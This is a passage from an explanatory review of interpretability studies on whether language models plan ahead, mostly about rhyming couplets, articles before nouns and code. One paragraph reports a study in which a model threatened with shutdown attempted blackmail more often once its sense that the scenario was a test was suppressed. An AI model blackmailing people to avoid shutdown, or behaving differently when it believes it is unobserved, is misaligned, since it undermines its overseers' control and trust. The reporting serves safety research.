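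One task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. The other task was to find a path through a graph from a list of its links, much like Bachmann and Nagarajan's star task. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt computations contained more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network works backwards from the goal. When there were four nodes in between, information about later nodes also remained comparatively high.

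The researchers conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. But the tasks differ in how much the prompt determines. A graph allows only a few correct paths, while a grammar allows many continuations, so later tokens in a grammar's text depend less on the prompt whatever the network does. Mutual information therefore can't show whether the network plans less far ahead or the text is harder to predict. For web text, they found most of the information about the next tokens in the last layers and the most recent 16 positions.

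The path-finding experiment also tested whether the network represents solutions it doesn't use. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. Using only the cases the model solved, the researchers compared how much they could learn from the prompt computations about the unused correct path and about the decoy. They tested ordinary next-token training and a variant that trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

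| Nodes in the path | Training | Accuracy | Information about the unused path ÷ information about the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| 6 | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above one, so the network represented the unused solution more strongly than the decoy. The effect is much weaker for the longer paths, and weakest for the model with 60 per cent accuracy. If the decoy also leaves from the start node, a random choice among the three paths would be right about two thirds of the time, so this model may have learned little about how to tell the paths apart.

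A hidden state can represent two possible routes even if it can't be used to predict a random choice between them, as the results for the shorter paths illustrate. These results don't show that the network compares the routes before choosing one. If it works backwards from the goal, it will reach both correct paths and miss the decoy, so traces of the unused path could be left over from the search. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether these traces affect the path the model writes.

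## The rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse is a useful test of planning because only the last word of a line has to rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense in the sentence. A model could manage this by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme at the end, or by picking the rhyme first and writing a line to suit it. The researchers' evidence suggests that Claude had candidate rhymes ready before it began the line, although they had expected it to look for one at the end.

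### How an attribution graph works

A language model of this kind consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position with large numbers of artificial neurons. Many of these neurons perform several unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP layers using features. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which does roughly the same computation in more readable steps.

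The replacement model makes errors, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever its activity differs from the original model's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They can then calculate how much each feature adds to later features and to the score of the output token. For example, if a feature has an activity of 2 and each unit of activity raises the score for "rabbit" by 0.3, the feature contributes 0.6.

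An *attribution graph* is a map of these contributions, with features as its nodes. To make it readable, the researchers trace the contributions back from the output token, remove the parts that matter little, and manually group features with related meanings.

The researchers tested the hypotheses they drew from the graph by changing features in Claude itself, as they did for the question about the capital of Texas. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some effects inside the network are bound to match the graph because the method holds activity in the earlier layers at chosen values, so the researchers give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

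### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break, before the first word of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words with a similar ending, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These contributed to features that made the model write "rabbit" at the end of the second line. If Claude had improvised, features for the rhyme and for the meaning of the line would instead have combined at the last position to produce "rabbit".

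The model could use either candidate. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit".

They then tested whether the position mattered by suppressing both candidates and activating a feature for "green", which had played the same role in another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" elsewhere could hardly have had an effect, because its planning features were active only at the line break. But adding "green" at a later token could have made the model write "green", and it didn't. This is good evidence that the model looks up the rhyme at the line break.

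This causal result is much clearer than the one for animals in children's stories, where replacing the hidden states at the end of the prompt rarely produced the intended animal. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that Claude stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks in other tasks, such as recognising harmful requests. Pochinkov and colleagues' results for the blank lines between paragraphs fit this pattern.

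### The words before the rhyme

The evidence so far shows only forward planning, because Claude could have stored "rabbit" and then improvised until it needed the word. To test whether the stored word also shaped the rest of the line, the researchers made a second graph, starting from the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

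They also let the model rewrite the whole second line after each change, taking 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. The model restructured the line so that it led to the new word, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition of backward planning. The word "like" depended on the word the model was going to end the line with, unlike the "is" in Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about Austin.

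To test this beyond one poem, the researchers activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature before the second line of 25 randomly sampled poems. The line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The words would rarely have appeared there by chance, because they didn't rhyme with the first lines that the researchers show.

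One of these poems begins with moonlight, and its second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". The model instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was activated and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was activated. Both new lines build up to their last word, but they no longer rhyme with "light". The experiment therefore shows how Claude uses a word that is active at the line break, but not how it chooses that word.

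The second of these lines also begins with the same word as the original, but the rest is different. Nainani and colleagues' test requires the next token to change, so it could miss a plan like this.

The chosen word often came at the end of the line, after words that led up to it. A tendency to write about rabbits or the colour green wouldn't explain that. Some of the lines, though, support the idea that activating "rabbit" simply makes the model write about rabbits. In a poem about books, the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and one line that the researchers present as a success ends in "hare". Counting how often the chosen word also appeared earlier in the line would help to separate this explanation from planning.

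The usual caution about strong steering also applies, because Lindsey and colleagues typically inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which does more than remove it. The graph for "like" makes this less worrying, because it traces the influence of "rabbit" in an unaltered run.

They also found a sign of backward planning in the same model's written reasoning. In one case, Claude started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Here too, what was due to come later shaped what the model wrote first, but the plan covered a step in a calculation, not the organisation of a response.

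### What the couplet leaves open

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other rhymes, or Claude may sometimes improvise, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 70 per cent success rate doesn't help, because it measures how often Claude follows a word that the researchers supply, not how often it plans one itself.

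The examples were also not a representative sample of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, chosen from cases in which the method worked. Even there, the graph covers only a small part of the computation. The error terms have no interpretation, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model uses information from the line break when it reaches the end of the line.

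The plan is short, since "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line and the model had to prepare for it over only six words. Rhyming also makes it unusually useful to choose a particular word early, whereas most sentences in an essay could end well in many ways. The couplet is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude plans in ordinary prose.

The case also can't show that fine-tuning produced the plan, because the researchers ran the experiment on the finished commercial model and not on its base model. Next-token training alone could have produced the plan, since a network that has already represented "rabbit" can predict "like" more accurately. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment and have had to test open models instead.

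### Words held in advance in newer Claude models

A similar case in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

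J = average of ∂s(t′) / ∂h(t), for positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the hidden state in that layer at position t, and s(t′) is the hidden state at or near the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h(t) affects s(t′). The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying a hidden state by J and then by the weights that normally turn the final hidden state into token scores gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

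The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the hidden states and left everything else unchanged. The ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning".

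This supports the earlier finding with a different method, but the evidence for backward planning is weaker. The researchers made the exchange at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on a rhyme stored at the line break. "Light" is also so closely associated with "morning" that strengthening it might have prompted "morning" directly. The couplet is only one example, whereas Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 prompts for questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. Exchanging that fact for another changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as intended in 70 per cent of them.

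They did test more widely whether the lens could read a rhyme at the line break. The lens found the expected word more reliably than two older methods did. One of those, trained to match the model's next-token predictions, found almost none of the rhymes. We would expect this if the hidden state contained the rhyme separately from the next token, which at a line break usually starts the new line.

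Another experiment examined a strategy instead of a word. The model was shown a series of choices between A and B, was told whether the last one had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to choose again. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", depending on the outcome. Swapping these representations between the two situations reversed the model's choice in both directions. The model therefore represented a strategy that caused its answer, but the answer was a single letter, so the strategy had no intervening text to organise.

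Representations formed while reading can also affect much longer responses. In one fictional scenario, an AI system with access to company email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the system down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake" and related words throughout the run, the share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. However, these directions represent a judgement about the situation, not the content or order of the response. The removal also continued while the model was writing, so the effect may not have come from anything the model had decided beforehand.

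In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten words that the lens showed most strongly at each position, except those the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, although it could still classify text and extract answers from it. The removal would disrupt a plan for a poem, but it would also disrupt the choice of each word as the model went along. On school mathematics problems, the removal did less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

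The lens is poorly suited to finding an outline. It can detect only concepts that have a single token, and it gives a list of words without showing how they are related. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once. If a model had decided to discuss the river trade before the railways, the lens might show both topics but not their order. Because the researchers built it from texts of 128 tokens, it may also miss representations whose effects appear only much later.

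Gurnee and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base model, but they studied reactions such as sympathy and alarm rather than rhymes. While still reading the user's message, the tuned model represented these reactions more strongly than the base model did. This is an early sign of the reply's content, but not of its organisation.

Neither of these Anthropic studies tests whether a model plans a whole response. The newest model in either is Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, which Gurnee and colleagues used to study deceptive behaviour and the model's descriptions of experience. The studies therefore don't show whether the frontier models of 2026 plan entire answers, and the best causal evidence for planning in a Claude model still concerns a single line of verse.

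## The rhyme test repeated on open models

Four studies have repeated the rhyme test on models whose weights anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and call implicit planning a "universal mechanism". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that relies on rhyme information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Nainani and colleagues gave a small model the line about the carrot and concluded that it improvised its rhyme. Most of the conflict arises because the researchers define a plan differently and intervene at different points in the text.

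### Steering a couplet towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues worked with rhyme families, which are sets of rhyming words such as "king", "ring" and "wing". They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten families, then used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 to test the result. They tested Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

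To move a couplet from the "-ing" family to the "-ight" family, for example, the researchers compute

v = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "-ight" lines − average hidden state for "-ing" lines)

Both averages come from the same layer and the same position, which is either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The researchers add v to the hidden state at that one position and let the model write the second line. Multiplying v by a factor somewhat above 1 gave more consistent results, probably because the averages are imprecise.

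In one example from Gemma-2-9B, the first line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", and the model normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the fifth-to-last word onward. If steering had changed only the last word, the line would have ended "where true joy will light", which makes little sense.

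The researchers sampled 50 couplets for each test line. Steered models produced the target rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the correct one. Only the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, the models worst at rhyming, did so much less often. These results use the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, so they show the most this kind of steering achieved.

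A new rhyme shows only that the hidden state influences the end of the line. To find out whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. One prompt, for instance, was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". If the rhyme had affected only the last word, the rest of the line should give no hint of it. But in all 23 models, the new word came from the line's rhyme family more often than expected by chance. This happened nearly as often for lines steered to a new rhyme as for ordinary lines.

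The rhymes in the ordinary lines could also come from meaning, because some rhyming words are related, as "night", "light" and "bright" are. A second line about nightfall may end in "light" simply because it continues the subject of the first. The researchers estimated chance from how often the other rhyme families appeared, which doesn't account for this. Steering partly addresses this problem, because it changes only one hidden state and leaves the words of the first line alone. However, an average over lines that end in "light" or "night" may carry some of the meaning of those words as well as their sound.

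### How the rhyme reaches the second line

An attention layer contains many *heads*, each of which copies information from selected earlier positions. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues identified two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break at every token of the second line, but they significantly affect the output only at certain points, usually towards the end.

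To measure this in the couplet about the bird's wing, the researchers compared the scores of two tokens after "Soaring above": "bathed", which begins the steered ending, and "where", which begins the original one. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. Without steering, "bathed" scored 14.5 lower than "where", so the odds against it were about two million to one. With steering at the line break, it scored 3.39 higher, so the odds were about 30 to 1 in its favour.

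The researchers then removed the steering and replaced only the outputs of the two heads with the outputs they had produced under steering. "Bathed" now scored 2.06 higher than "where". The two heads therefore reproduced

(2.06 + 14.5) / (3.39 + 14.5) = 93%

of the effect. In three other couplets, they reproduced 89, 66 and 59 per cent. This is good evidence that rhyme information affects the choice of words well before the end of the line. However, it comes from only four couplets, and the researchers looked specifically at points where steering strongly changed the model's predictions.

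### The rhyme word and the line break

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This difference matters for deciding whether the models planned.

If the first line ended in "light" instead of "wing", any model that can rhyme would produce a different rhyme, even if it selects the rhyme only at the last word. Changing the hidden state of "wing" in an early layer has much the same effect. It changes the constraint that the first line imposes, so the new rhyme doesn't show that the model had already planned how to meet it.

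The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If changing its hidden state changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there and used it later. But this information may be only the constraint, such as "rhyme with *-ight*", and not a word the model has already chosen.

The features that Maar and colleagues found fit this explanation. One feature in Gemma-2-9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line that ends in such a word. It doesn't respond to the line break after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the words but not specifically to the line break, which is consistent with line-break steering failing in that model.

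The researchers also tried to steer the models towards one of two rhyming words. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B a first line ending in "tight" and steered them at the line break towards either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The experiment used only one test line. The researchers also built the steering vectors from only a handful of prompts, so poor vectors may partly explain the weak effect.

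Another experiment shows that the rhyme word and the line break can substitute for each other. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers prevented later tokens from attending to one or both positions. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked and well when only one was, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when neither was blocked. An experiment that changes only one position can therefore underestimate how much the model uses the information there.

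### Readable in several models, used in one

Ma and Rui tested Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

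To test whether the models used this information, the researchers ran five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. They copied the hidden state at one position from the second run into the first and sampled 20 continuations. In a successful case, the line that should have rhymed with "fright" rhymed with "fear" instead: "and hoped that someone would appear".

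The table shows how often the model switched to the second prompt's rhyme when they overwrote every layer at one position:

| Model | Rhyme word overwritten | Line break overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

They also overwrote one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, changes at the rhyme word were very effective in early layers but much less so from about layer 30. Changes at the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33, so the model seems to transfer the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changes at the rhyme word remained effective in every layer, and changes at the line break had almost no effect in any layer.

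Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this transfer. Replacing the outputs of up to three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing all five produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui replaced the five heads' outputs with the outputs these heads gave when only the hidden state at the rhyme word had changed. This produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the peak rate from overwriting the whole hidden state.

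These results agree with those of Maar and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both studies found that changing the rhyme word works in models of all three families, and both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma-2-9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found that the line break mattered. Ma and Rui also repeated their main comparison with steering vectors, and again found an effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B. The difference between overwriting and steering therefore can't explain the papers' different conclusions.

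The experiment provides little evidence about backward planning. The listed prompts already contain the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model has few words left in which to prepare for the rhyme. The researchers measured only whether the rhyme changed. The results are also imprecise because there were only five prompt pairs, and the success rate at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across them.

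The lack of an effect at the line break in the other models shows that they don't depend on a plan stored there. It doesn't show that they improvised, because they could still read the original rhyme word directly and start preparing for a rhyme partway through the second line.

### How "accountant" brings about "an"

To find out how a planned noun affects the article before it, Hanna and Ameisen used *feature circuits*, which are similar to the attribution graphs for Claude. In Qwen3-14B, the features for "accountant" at the word "is" activate features that promote "a" or "an", and these make "an" more likely. They found the same pattern with a test set of 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Qwen3-14B was the smallest model to produce "an" reliably.

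Changing the noun features changes how likely "an" is, but a feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers multiplied the noun features by five while holding all other features at their original values. The effect was much weaker, and the correct article became less likely as often as it became more likely. The noun features must therefore affect the article largely through the intermediate features. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help the model either.

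The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have the same kind of noun features, and boosting those features made "an" much more likely. When these models fail to write "an", far fewer of the features are active than when they succeed. They therefore seem to fail mainly because they don't activate the noun features early or strongly enough.

A model can know an answer without planning for it. Smaller Qwen-3 models, asked to finish a sentence about how many animals remain, can calculate that the answer is 1 but still write "there are 1 dog". The calculation doesn't influence the earlier verb. The 8-billion-parameter model chooses this verb correctly but still often fails with "an".

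The ability also depends on the language. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model chose "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and the models mostly lacked features for the coming noun. In Chinese, where the measure word before a noun must suit that noun, swapping noun features between sentences produced the intended measure word in up to 52 per cent of cases, though the test used only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, wherever it improves their predictions enough to be worthwhile.

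### Questions with a planned answer

In Maar and colleagues' question-answering test, steering towards a different noun also shifted the article before it in all 23 models. But when the question strongly suggested another answer, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question that asked for it directly did.

The steering vector comes from comparing questions and usually worked best at the last word of the question, so it may change how the model interprets the question rather than an answer it has already formed. The new article before the noun would still show that the model takes the coming noun into account, but not that it had chosen the noun at the position where the researchers intervened.

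A small experiment with Gemma-3-27B tested whether steering changed the model's answer directly or only through the words before it. When asked "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the model normally answered that there "are 3". When the researchers steered it towards 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. Without steering, it never wrote "1", even when they supplied the word "is", so the steering vector must have affected the number itself and not only the verb.

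Steering worked unusually well on that question. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, it changed the number to 1 only 9 per cent of the time. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53 per cent of cases but never changed the number to 3. If a single representation of the answer controlled both the verb and the number, they should have changed together more often. Gemma-3-27B may partly represent "singular or plural" separately from the number.

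### Why Qwen-3's couplets look mostly improvised

Hanna and Ameisen then gave 985 first lines of couplets to Qwen-3 models. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The larger models' circuits show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. As the line nears its end, features that track position in the poem activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound "-ayed" then activate in the second line and raise the score of "laid". In all but the smallest model, suppressing the features for the approaching end of the line reduced rhyming to below 20 per cent. Strengthening them near the start of the line made the rhyme come more than two words early.

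Hanna and Ameisen next changed the intended rhyme by suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling alone would explain. Hanna and Ameisen count the new rhyme as forward planning, but because they intervened at the end of the first line, they may only have changed the sound that the second line had to rhyme with.

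The researchers found no clear sign of backward planning. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model complete each line with the steering still applied. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the different words in the steered line didn't make that rhyme easier to reach.

When the researchers stopped steering, the model produced the original rhyme almost every time after the original line, but only about 60 per cent of the time after the steered one. This difference does not by itself show that the original line prepared for its rhyme, because the researchers had selected only couplets that the model had completed with a correct rhyme, so the figure for the original line was bound to be high.

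Maar and colleagues found evidence of backward planning in every model, including those from the Qwen-3 family, but their test is more sensitive to weak preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the first line, so only the remaining words in the second could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which strongly pushed the model towards the new rhyme whatever came before it and could easily have hidden a small effect of the preceding words. Their rule for finding sound features also missed many of them, which may have weakened the intervention. The two results would be compatible if the earlier words in Qwen-3's lines make the rhyme slightly more likely, but the model mostly determines it near the end of the line.

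### Planned words in ordinary prose

In a small minority of the couplets, features for a specific word became active before the model wrote it. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model ended a line with "in the night". To test whether such features could also organise prose, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them while the model continued the openings of children's stories.

In one story, strengthening the "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream". So the word before "dream" sometimes suited it, as backward planning would produce.

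A text counted as a success only if it was coherent, contained the chosen word and adapted the preceding words to fit it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time. Strong steering could also force the word into places where it made no sense. Larger models adapted the context more often, but "in the night" is a common phrase, and producing it requires looking only a few words ahead.

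### "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B the first line that Claude 3.5 Haiku had followed with a line ending in "rabbit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features at any earlier word met the researchers' criteria for planning.

They then examined the circuit for the last word. One group of features responded to sounds in the rhyme, and another to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that favoured "habit" had a causal effect only when the model was about to write it. The model therefore seems to have improvised the word at the end of the line by combining the sound with the idea of compulsion. The word "crunchy" in the same line supports this, since it suits a carrot better than a habit.

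This conclusion rests on a single couplet. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders that were built for the base version of the model and covered only the outputs of its MLP layers, so they could have missed a relevant representation. Their strict criteria for a plan require a feature that favours the future word itself, so a feature for its sound doesn't qualify. Maar and colleagues, however, set out to change this kind of sound information. A network that stores the sound early and computes the word late could therefore count as planning in their study but improvising in this one.

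### What each study counts as a plan

The following comparison shows how much depends on the content of the supposed plan and the position of the test.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme | Do the words before the rhyme lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme sound, at the rhyme word | Strong in nearly all 23 models | Yes, when the first line is removed |
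| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme sound, at the line break | Strong only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Yes, in those two models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Sound features, at the end of the first line | Moderate in larger Qwen-3 models | No clear evidence |
| Ma and Rui | Whole hidden state, at the line break | Strong only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for the future word, at earlier tokens | No evidence of planning in Gemma-2-2B | No |

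Planning can therefore be called "universal" only in the broad sense that the required sound influences some of the words before the rhyme. The studies give much less support to the stronger idea that a model picks a word at the line break and then writes a line to suit it. Among these open models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B come closest to doing this, but they seem to represent mainly a sound at the line break. The Haiku experiment, by contrast, found "rabbit" and "habit" represented there as separate candidates.

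### From one word to a whole response

In all these tests, the model has to work out which word to aim for, but the prompt leaves it little choice. The first line of a couplet determines the rhyme, and a description of someone who handles financial records largely determines the noun. An essay on how a city grew rich could credit either the river trade or the railways, so a plan for it would have to include a choice that the prompt leaves open. The choice between "light" and "night" is a small example of this kind, and steering the open models at the line break had only a limited effect on it.

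The circuits also give little reason to expect a general planning mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head seems important there. Qwen-3 can prepare for an English noun without doing the same for a Spanish one. A model that has learned to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next may not have learned anything that would help it organise an argument over several paragraphs.

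In the most direct test on ordinary text, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming words in continuations of web pages, books and other documents. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The hidden state at one position therefore seems to contain little information about exact words that far away. It could still contain an outline, because a plan to discuss railways in the next paragraph would not determine most of that paragraph's words.

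Qwen-3 refers back to the first line when a rhyme is due. This suggests how a model could write an orderly response without an outline. When writing an essay, for example, it could refer back to the request and its own text each time a new topic is due.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may help explain why the models plan so little, since a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an". They expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more strongly, because a model has to continue from its own mistakes. None of the four studies separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training, so this remains a hypothesis.

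## The same model before and after instruction tuning

Researchers have to compare a model before and after tuning to find out whether the tuned model's plans come from tuning. Tuning might create plans that the base model lacks, or it might strengthen or choose between plans already there. It might also leave planning unchanged and only make the text more predictable, which would make later words easier to read from the hidden states.

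The comparisons below use the tuned versions that developers released. Developers often use reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning on these versions, so a difference from the base model could come from either.

### How to detect a planned token in code

Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, the small model that seemed to improvise its rhyme for "grab it". They used short Python problems because Gemma 2's training data contain a lot of code.

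They count a feature as part of a plan if it meets two criteria. The first is *future-token encoding*. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, and multiplying this direction by the weights that produce the final token scores shows which tokens' scores the feature raises most. The feature meets the criterion if the model later writes one of those tokens.

The researchers test the second criterion, *precursor influence*, by subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position. The subtraction must change the next token and the text leading up to the later token that the feature encodes, and must make that token disappear. They call it improvisation when a feature encodes a later token but affects it only at the position just before it.

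They leave a case unclassified if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to that earlier occurrence. They also leave it unclassified if the subtraction produces nonsense, as in one problem where suppressing a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks.

The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens has about 42 million combinations of feature and position. The researchers narrowed the search in five steps:

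1. For the token the model is about to write, they find a small set of features that preserves at least 60 per cent of the prediction when all others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. They keep the features that encode a later token, and group those that encode the same token in the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They subtract each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
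4. For each group that passes, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position that still has the effect.
5. They check which of the remaining features affect the later token only just before the model writes it.

### A formula, a sorted list and a comma

One problem asks for a function that calculates the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The formula is

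T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

so T(5) is 35. The tuned model deals with small values of n first and then writes this formula. When it was about to write the opening bracket, the features behind that prediction included some that encode the "2", which comes about a dozen tokens later. With these suppressed, the model instead wrote that each tetrahedral number is the previous one plus 1. This makes T(5) equal to 5, so the program fails its tests. The case meets both criteria.

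However, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "find" doesn't depend on the words that follow. That state can't contain a plan for the tetrahedral number formula, even if changing it affects the program. To show that the model planned the formula, the researchers would need to find the same effect at a position after the words "tetrahedral number".

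The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" instead of "2". This is probably a misprint, since the altered program still contains "1". If it isn't a misprint, the case should have remained unclassified, because "1" already appears in the code.

A problem about digits provides better evidence. Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the function must return 321, the largest number they can form. The tuned model sorts the digits and joins them in reverse order. Before it writes the first line of code, features in the 18th layer encode "sort". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a program that returns only the largest digit, 3. The model has read the whole problem by the time the features are active, so they could represent a method for solving it. But "sort" appears in the first instruction the model writes.

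A third problem is to sort a list of pairs, each a school subject and a mark, by mark. After "sorted(marks", the tuned model writes a comma and then code to sort by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing features for that "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program would sort by subject name. The comma makes sense only if something follows it, much as "an" makes sense only before certain nouns. But the earliest of these features is in the first layer, at the word "sorted", so it may reflect little more than what often follows that word.

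### Two formulas in the base model

The base model answers the tetrahedral problem with the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 9 for n = 5. Nainani and colleagues found features that encode "2" in both the base and tuned models, but in the base model they also found features that encode a minus sign. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that the base model had two competing plans and that the tuned model has only the correct one.

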